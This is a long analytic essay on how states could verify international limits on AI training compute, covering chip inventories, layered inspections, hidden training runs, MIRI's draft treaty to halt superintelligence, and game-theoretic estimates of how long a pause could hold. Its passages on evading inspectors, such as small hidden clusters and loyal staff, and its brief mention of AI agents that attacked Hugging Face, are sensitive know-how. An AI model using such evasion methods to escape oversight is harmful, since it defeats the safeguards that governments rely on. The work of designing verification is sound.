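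Next, they would locate the data centres. Large ones need a lot of power and cooling, so satellites can find many of them. Inspectors could then visit and compare the chips inside with the inventory.

The operators would also have to record what the chips computed by keeping the training code and data, copies of the model saved at intervals during training, and figures for how busy the chips had been. They would not hand all this over, but they could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered the file.

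Inspectors could then check the records by rerunning a random sample of stretches of the training from the saved copies and seeing whether the results matched. If a company had falsified 5 percent of the stretches, checking 60 chosen at random would expose it about 95 percent of the time. Inspectors could also add up all the declared work and compare it with what the company's chips could have done, much as inspectors compare inputs and outputs at chemical plants.

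The last task is to protect secrets throughout, since the same records contain some of the most valuable information an AI company owns.

A cheater has to defeat only one of these steps. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of exposing a false record but a 20 percent chance of finding a secret data centre, a sensible cheater would build the secret data centre, and the whole system would catch that cheater only 20 percent of the time.

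### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues want several independent checks, so that one can catch what another misses. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover the whole problem.

| Layer | What it could still catch if the others failed | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips, which log the chip's work | False records of what a declared chip computed, in more detail than any other layer | Needs research, and possibly new chips |
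| Network taps, which read data passing between chips | Undeclared training on chips whose built-in features can't be trusted | Needs research; some versions would fit existing chips |
| Sensors for power use and other physical signs | Work that is missing from the digital records, because chips use power whatever the logs show | Needs research; would fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | A secret data centre with no monitoring devices in it | Mostly ready; results uncertain |
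| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in a cover story, even if nobody comes forward | Mostly ready; results uncertain |
| National intelligence | A secret project in a country that has stopped cooperating | In use; hard to prove to third parties |

Technical checks would be most useful against cheating at declared sites. A network tap can't monitor a chip that nobody knows about, although regular inventories might reveal that some chips were missing. If a government equipped a secret data centre, inspectors would depend mainly on people and intelligence.

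The Soviet germ weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and still stayed largely hidden for years, which is a discouraging precedent for relying on whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Training a large model takes fewer people than a germ weapons programme, but those people would be harder to fool about what they were doing.

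Paying whistleblowers might help expose violations. In 2026 the American Senate passed a bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines and protect them from retaliation, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Rewards would work best where whistleblowers could collect them safely, which probably excludes secret laboratories in authoritarian states.

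### What is ready and what would take years

Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assumes conditions that make verification harder: developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms will quickly get more out of the same chips, armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so inspectors would have many more places to check under the Oxford report's assumptions.

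Their conclusions are still fairly hopeful.

| Kind of agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
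| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

A limit on training belongs in the fourth row. Harack and colleagues think states could verify such a limit within a few years by installing simple monitoring hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. The last row includes much of what Trump and Xi reportedly discussed in Shenzhen. A rule requiring people to take part in major military operations would be hard to check even after years of work, because the systems are mobile and secret.

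Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technology. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Companies including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced some of the necessary chip security features, but the current versions can probably be hacked. In one pilot, the UK AI Security Institute used such features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

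It seems governments could start with inventories, interviews and whistleblowers now, but a reliable check on what chips compute is several years away. The researchers' five-year estimate is a judgement about work that had mostly not begun when they made it. Seismologists needed two decades to develop and test the monitoring methods for the nuclear test ban, though they didn't have billions of dollars of commercial chip engineering to draw on. The five years also start only when governments begin the "serious effort".

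### A hidden training run

Suppose inspectors are trying to detect a state secretly training a model with 10^26 calculations, the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, roughly an H100's speed in practice, the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. The state could finish it in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. They would draw about 40 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment.

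That is about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes use, but many ordinary data centres use as much, so this one would be unlikely to stand out in satellite images. The chips would also be easy to obtain. Measured in H100-equivalents, the run would need about 4 percent of the chips smuggled under Epoch AI's middle estimate, and 10 percent under its lowest. Epoch AI counts the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the $510 million worth that allegedly reached China in a few weeks of 2025 would have been almost exactly enough for the run.

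Perhaps no one in China could have started such a run immediately, because many of the smuggled chips went to different buyers in small lots. Training one model on scattered chips is difficult, although Harack and colleagues assume it will get easier. But an error in the chip count that seems tolerable for export controls could leave enough chips uncounted for several forbidden runs.

The same arithmetic applies at declared sites. If power sensors were accurate to 3 percent across a million declared chips, the margin of error would equal 30,000 chips, which is more than the hidden run would use.

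Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance of detecting the run each month. Over a year, the chance that they miss it every time is 0.9^12, or 28 percent, so they have a 72 percent chance of finding it. This is well above the one-in-three chance that deterred cheating in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. But the run takes only 100 days, and the chance of finding it by then is 29 percent. If the state used twice as many chips and finished in 50 days, the chance would fall to 16 percent.

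Finding the data centre afterwards still has some value, because it might lead to sanctions. But a finished model is a file that its owners can copy, and no inspector could be sure of having found every copy. Daley says that a system that detects a forbidden run only after somebody has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". An illegal missile is different because it stays in its silo after inspectors find it, so the other side can demand its destruction.

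Inspectors would need a 50 percent chance of finding the 100-day run each month to have a 90 percent chance of finding it before it ended. Baker's layers could help, since six independent methods, each with a 10 percent monthly chance, would together have an 88 percent chance of finding it in that time. In practice the methods wouldn't be independent, because a small and loyal staff would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The chances from month to month aren't independent either, since a site that has escaped notice for three months is probably well hidden.

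Inspectors would also have to decide quickly how to respond to an ambiguous sign, such as a warehouse using more power than its owners could explain. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps: ask for an explanation, investigate, demand closer monitoring, and then demand a temporary shutdown or impose partial penalties. Each step takes time, and the training run in this example lasts only about three months.

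### Checking a model without seeing it

Inspections would be useless if the inspected side refused them. An AI company has good reason to refuse, because anyone who copied its model weights would have its product. Privacy-preserving checks are meant to let an inspector learn only whether a company kept a rule.

One method, confidential computing, lets an inspector run a test on a company's model without either side seeing what the other has supplied. A program that both sides examined beforehand runs the test and releases only a signed answer, such as "pass" or "fail". That answer is too short to contain a stolen model, and the company can't prepare for the test because it doesn't know the questions.

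The "room" can be part of a chip or a whole building. If it is in a chip, both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which would be hard for China when the chip is American, or for the United States when it comes from Huawei. The separate data centre that Harack and colleagues propose partly avoids this problem. Both governments could inspect the building and its equipment, guard it together and rerun samples of each other's training there.

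As with the information barriers for nuclear warheads, the host would have to trust the device. Governments would probably want to take sample devices apart and test them for years before letting one near their best models.

### Whether better monitoring leads to more suspicion

Daley doubts that engineering alone can resolve the conflict between transparency and security. A single "pass" result reveals almost nothing, but a long series of them could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Records of idle or broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records to work out when the next model was due. AI makes such inferences easier, and a rival could keep the data and analyse it again with better tools in ten years.

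Daley thinks this starts a vicious circle. A government that fears what its rival might infer limits the data it provides, which makes the rival less sure that the government is complying. Critics in the rival's country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, as opponents of the nuclear test ban did, and stricter checks make the first government more afraid of spying. A better instrument can therefore make agreement harder. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, AI might increase what each inspection reveals faster than it reduces how much inspection a deal needs.

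The optimists reply that new technology lets states check more while intruding less. With satellites and remote sensors, states can check sensitive buildings without sending inspectors inside, and cryptography can limit what a check reveals. Harack and colleagues point out that cryptographic checks already support the whole internet, and think states could verify computing on the same scale while protecting everyone's secrets.

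Cryptography can limit what one answer to an inspector gives away, but not what a rival concludes by combining that answer with everything else it knows. The rival can already buy satellite images and read job advertisements without any agreement, so the risk depends on how much the inspections would add. A yes-or-no answer about one declared run would probably add little, while continuous records of every chip would add a great deal. This favours narrow rules with few questions, though such rules also leave more room to cheat.

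Daley wants states to specify what each check can reveal besides whether a country is complying, test how much leaks when someone combines many results, and let the inspected country see what inspectors kept. He expects these measures to slow the circle but not stop it. He also assumes that both governments want some warning of what the other is doing. A government confident of winning might not.

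### Getting more from less computing

A limit on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is based on the assumption that more compute produces a more capable model. This holds at any one time, but the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling as algorithms improve. If it halved every year, then after two years the hidden run in the earlier example would need only a quarter of the compute that the limit was meant to catch. It would take 7,200 chips for 100 days and about 10 megawatts. With newer chips, it would need even fewer.

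Governments could lower the limit as methods improved. But each reduction would cover smaller data centres, more companies and more harmless work, eventually including universities and ordinary businesses. Inspections would become more intrusive and less reliable. Baker and colleagues think this approach probably cannot indefinitely prevent AI from gaining a particular ability. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while countries prepare defences. They say states could gain more time, at a high cost, by also restricting chip production and perhaps large experiments on algorithms.

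Developers can also improve a model's results without training it again. A "reasoning" model that uses more computing on each question can solve harder problems, and many copies can work on one task together. Daley accepts that these methods can add capabilities that a limit on training would miss. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so after their training, so a rule that counted only training would not have covered the attack.

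An agreement could cover running models as well as training them, and Baker and colleagues design their checks for both. But running a model is harder to check by repeating the work, because the model may answer the same question differently the second time unless engineers closely control the conditions. The work is also spread over the machines that serve paying customers, whose questions and files would become part of the records.

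## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence and how long a pause could hold

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed proposal so far for binding governments on AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the United States and China to sign first and other countries to join. They think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, but they argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, possibly one lasting decades. They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign.

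### What the draft forbids

Most of the limits depend on training compute or on the number of chips in one place, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 calculations | Free, with no need to report it |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 calculations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 calculations | Banned |
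| Any training with more than 10^24 calculations | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a monitored data centre |

The treaty's main ban on training starts at a hundredth of the compute threshold in California's SB 53. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, was trained with about four times that much compute. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones above the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need.

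Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier for a hidden training run, they would take about five years to reach 10^24 calculations, so small unmonitored clusters could hardly break the main ban. But the same chips would reach 10^23 in six months, enough to break the rule on retraining existing models, which may already be very capable. A cheater could do this without owning enough chips to attract an inspector.

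The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to work out what a company intended. The Acheson-Lilienthal group avoided the same problem in 1946 by proposing to forbid national uranium mines whatever their purpose. However, the draft also bans research that would "significantly increase" the abilities of general AI models while allowing work on medicine, robotics and other specific uses, so officials would have to judge whether a project was banned or allowed.

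Unlike the European AI rules, the draft has no national security exemption. Military and intelligence data centres would get more automated checks and fewer visits from foreigners, but somebody would still have to confirm that they were not training forbidden models. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might find this lighter treatment unfair.

### Inspections, penalties and countries outside the treaty

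An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. It would oversee a technical body that tracked chips, checked how their owners used them and updated the limits. The council would also approve challenge inspections, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, a power much like the one Congress gave the American president over chemical inspections. The draft partly makes up for this by committing both countries to monitor each other with their own intelligence services.

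MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would give an accused government five days to answer. If the council confirmed a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. A council member could presumably veto its own punishment, but other countries could still act on credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. They could restrict trade, ban visas and, if nothing else worked, attack the facility with cyber weapons or military force. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit harm to bystanders and stop once the forbidden work stopped. Unlike Baruch's plan, the draft keeps the veto, but it lets countries act despite it, which Acheson thought they could do anyway.

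The same threat of force would apply to states outside the treaty. Members would also refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give those states a reason to join. Outsiders could at first still rent chips in members' monitored data centres, though members could end that too. Scher and colleagues think the treaty has to cover outsiders because a pause by America alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by America and China without global enforcement would last a couple of years.

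### Whether China or the United States could cheat

In a post on the online forum LessWrong, MIRI responds to the objection that China would sign the treaty and then start a secret project. MIRI argues that inspectors and intelligence agencies could find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones, and that the fear of punishment would deter most cheating. The post includes a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, though the number should fall as hidden chips wear out.

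Even at the low end of that guess, 10,000 hidden H100s could do about 3.5 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days. That is 35 times the banned amount and more than three times the level that GPT-4 was the first model to pass. At the high end, the hidden chips could do 50 times as much. MIRI expects the number of hidden chips to be too low to matter much, but says this is hard to predict.

MIRI relies heavily on enforcement to cover what inspectors miss. In what the post calls "verification at gunpoint", leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone would demand proof that a rival was not building it, and threaten to destroy the rival's data centres if the rival did not provide it.

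Many of the same safeguards would work equally well if the United States were suspected of cheating. Chinese inspectors would have to approve each large training run in the United States, and MIRI suggests placing both American and Chinese auditors inside companies such as OpenAI. A president who wanted a secret project would also have to hide it from journalists, Congress and the company's staff.

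But the United States has more chips to hide, and the Commerce Department has struggled to track the ones American companies sell. Its secret data centres would also have fewer foreign visitors than others. Congress could write exceptions into American law, as it did for the chemical weapons treaty.

Threats of force would help least. America and China would each have to threaten to destroy data centres in a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. MIRI replies that leaders who feared extinction would take that risk. Perhaps they would, but if both governments were that afraid, they would already want to hold back and would mainly need reassurance about each other. People who say China would cheat generally doubt that its leaders are so afraid, and if these sceptics are right, the threat of force is least believable.

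### Why research is harder to check than chips

Better algorithms weaken a limit on compute, so the draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years 16 chips could do work that initially required more than 400. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

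Research leaves much less for an inspector to see. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret team would eventually want more chips to test them.

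Researchers are easier to watch. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can contribute to the most advanced AI, and MIRI guesses in a post that if the best 500 stopped, progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its present speed. Scher lists 28 ways to verify a research ban or make it easier to keep. To find secret projects, governments could pay whistleblowers, offer asylum to their families, interview staff, run sting operations, or search premises with a warrant from an international judge whom the host country had accepted. At declared companies, software could read all the code and report only suspected violations, and resident auditors could watch the work.

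One of the more useful ideas is to have inspectors check whether training on large monitored clusters uses any new methods. A secret team might still invent a method on eight chips, but it could not use it on those clusters without being detected. Some of the other verification methods are much weaker. Scher includes lie detectors but notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable, and signed statements from employees would not stop a determined government.

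Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on this research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, mostly because people and investors avoid illegal work. This seems plausible for companies and universities but less convincing for a state laboratory, whose staff might see themselves as patriots, as some Soviet germ weapons scientists did.

AI could make the number of human experts irrelevant. A state with a capable model and a secret data centre could run thousands of copies of the model as researchers, and inspectors could not interview them or expect them to defect. MIRI's post assumed that people still did most of the research, but Amodei's September essay suggests that this is already changing. In 2025, Scher and colleagues claimed that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it "today", and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues repeated the claim in the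 conference version in July 2026. By their own reasoning, the claim becomes harder to defend the longer governments wait.

### The enforcement breaking point

As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, some checks will stop working before others. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the level at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They divide the inspectors' job into preventing forbidden work on monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips.

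Inspectors would probably fail first at finding hidden chips. As a last resort, they can cut the power to a monitored data centre, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. Both measures work however small the forbidden project is, but a small data centre is hard to find because it looks much like any other building.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What a satellite could see | Calculations in 100 days |
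|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for the building | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Coolers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 3.5 × 10^23 |

The last column uses the same chip speed as before. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that searches start to miss sites smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner does not try to hide them. If the owner does, they say they cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The lower figure rests on one public study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

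MIRI's proposed ban on training starts at 10^24 calculations, which about 290 chips could do in 100 days. Inspectors would probably miss a run that only just broke this rule because it would need so few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that would ban training only above 10^27 calculations. A run that size would need about 290,000 chips to finish in the same time, which would be hard to hide, but a model trained with that much computation might already be dangerous.

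A limit that inspectors can't fully enforce may still provide a safety margin. If danger begins at 10^27 calculations, a cheater who gets away with 10^24 has done little harm, and inspectors could still catch anyone who goes much further before they reach the dangerous level. But the margin would shrink as training methods improved. If methods became three times more efficient each year, a model that needs 10^27 calculations now would need less than 3.5 × 10^25 in a little over three years, and 10,000 chips could then train it in 100 days. Research restrictions would have to slow that progress, or inspectors would have to get much better at finding small sites.

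### How long a pause could hold

Even if nobody improves the algorithms, a pause may become harder to keep because countries keep acquiring chips. Gan models a leader and a follower six months behind, both of which stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research.

In Gan's example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1. Secretly advancing is worth 3.2 to a country if the other side fails to respond in time, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors discover the advance in time, the other side restarts its own work and both are back in a race. With a chance q of timely discovery, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is less than the pause is worth once q exceeds about 32 percent.

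For the follower's cheating, "in time" means before the follower overtakes the leader's frozen model. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months, twice the six-month gap, because it gets 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it draws closer. But Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. A follower that began cheating after a year would have four times the computing power and would catch up in 8.6 months. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models had not changed.

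Inspectors would then have to work faster to keep the same 32 percent chance of discovery, which costs more money. Suppose they discover cheating m times a month on average. Their chance of doing so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so if the time available halves, m has to double. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27 times m. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to reach a 32 percent chance. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months once the pause has lasted 18.9 months. From then on, the pause fails Gan's main condition, because enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating.

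Deterrence is a fairly low standard of safety. If inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching a violation, a government that cheated anyway would get away with it 68 percent of the time.

The figure of 18.9 months is based on cheating by the follower. Gan also needs a figure for how long the follower would have to respond if the leader cheated, which the paper calls the leader's window, and fixes it at 12 months throughout the pause. But the leader's chips would multiply too. If the leader's cheating became decisive once it had made as much progress as 12 months of full-speed work would have brought at the outset, its window would shrink faster than the follower's, and the pause could hold for only 12.4 months. So if America leads, its own temptation to cheat could end a pause before China's did.

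### What would change the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |
| A country needs two months to restart its work | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind | It can't begin |
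| The leader expects 55 percent of control after a race, rather than half | 10.8 |
| The follower has to match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Gan chose the figure for the cost of monitoring and says that no evidence guides the values the example puts on survival and control, so 18.9 months should not be read as a forecast. The direction in which the result moves when an assumption changes is more informative. For instance, a pause between near equals is harder to keep because neither has much time to respond, so waiting for China to catch up before negotiating may be a mistake.

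The model also counts being overtaken as defeat. In Gan's simulation, a leader that ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If reaching that milestone first were all that mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

Fear of catastrophe can weaken a pause as well as strengthen it. In the example, governments think a race would have a 40 percent chance of ending in disaster, but in Gan's own simulation the chance is 80 percent. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than race against a cheater, so its threat to restart is not credible until six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. The pause could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

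Gan leaves out false alarms and the secrets that inspectors might learn. Both would probably make a pause harder to keep, and Coe and Vaynman consider the risk of exposing secrets the main reason arms control is rare. Repeated renewals could make a pause easier to keep, because each country would have more future cooperation to lose.

Gan uses a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as a test. The plan calls for a five-year pause, and none of the dates in the table comes close to that. But governments could make a pause hold longer. MIRI's draft lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If computing power stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling, unless a secret team found better algorithms.

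### How a pause would end

Before joining such a treaty, governments will want to know how they could leave it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set out conditions for deciding that it had achieved its purpose. Most set out only how a dissatisfied member could leave. Several let a country withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under such a clause in 2002. North Korea cited one when it announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many governments still don't accept that it has left.

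A pause could also have no end condition. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally can't leave a treaty that lacks an exit clause unless all members agree, the members originally meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Finke thinks this would limit governments' freedom a good deal and could keep the restrictions in place after the danger had passed. It might also make a government that badly wanted to leave more likely to cheat.

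Finke prefers a five-year pause, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming development. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. Any member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a large data centre. Finke includes the withdrawal clause mainly in case a country outside the treaty starts to catch up. But companies that expected the pause to end on a fixed date could spend its last year preparing to race.

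MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the council could make sure that the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence. But a great power that left because it felt threatened would be very unlikely to help dismantle its own data centres.

Scher and colleagues suggest ending the halt once researchers have been solving alignment problems successfully for years, experts agree that their methods work, and governments can control misuse. (Alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.) Any fundamental change to the treaty would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could prolong the pause by saying it was unconvinced. The country that was behind might have a reason to do so if it was using the time to catch up in chips.

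### Whether the leader could promise restraint

A country that is behind in AI has to worry about what the leader would do with a decisive advantage, as well as whether the leader is cheating. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They consider a United States that builds such AI rather than one that pauses, but a rival that believed the promise would have less reason to attack first, and probably less reason to race.

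Public promises are easy to make, and American voters might not punish a president who broke one to an adversary. Spending money to show good faith does not help much either, because a government that planned to dominate the world would spend just as much to be left alone until it was ready. Patell and Guest find it more promising for America to put down a refundable deposit that it would forfeit if it broke its word. The deposit would have to be worth more than America could gain from dominance, which may be impossible.

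Two further problems affect nearly every kind of promise. An advantage in AI could make America so powerful that today's penalties would no longer matter. Its intentions could also change with a new president or with the experience of having such power.

The firmest promise would be to build AI that could not, or would not, help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that describe how a model should behave. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and a rival would have to inspect the known models and confirm that there were no secret ones. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also suggests a political obstacle, since the American government would probably not welcome a model designed to refuse its orders in a conflict with China.

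Patell and Guest think several measures together might be enough, though no single one would be. They are more hopeful when a rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, since modest reassurance might then prevent a war.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

The most obvious drawback of a halt is that people would lose the benefits of better AI, perhaps for decades. MIRI's draft would reduce this loss by letting existing models run and making exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests. But it would stop progress in general models, which may turn out to be the most useful tools for science. Scher and colleagues accept the loss because they think the alternative is a substantial risk of extinction. Someone who puts that risk at one in a thousand could reasonably consider decades of delay far too great a sacrifice, and no treaty design would settle that disagreement.

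They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers the treaty needs. Officials would track chips, monitor researchers' work and decide which ideas people could publish. Scher warns that a bad government could use some of these methods for political repression. The authors reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built and controlled superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

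That reply is strong if superintelligence is near. If it is far off or impossible, the world would get the surveillance without avoiding anything worse. The reply also does little for countries outside the council. Shared control might protect the United States and China from each other, but other countries would have to trust the two of them to decide how much computing everyone else could have.

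Some critics worry instead that the draft is too lenient. Because it preserves chips, a country that openly broke the treaty could start a forbidden project quickly. If the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because people would still get some use from them, and because they hope inspections and threats would be enough.

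MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt its whole draft treaty at once. In the first stage of its plan, the United States and China would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and would start tracking their own chips. In the second, they would open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would then negotiate limits that inspectors could check. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but neither government has promised to tell the other about its training runs.
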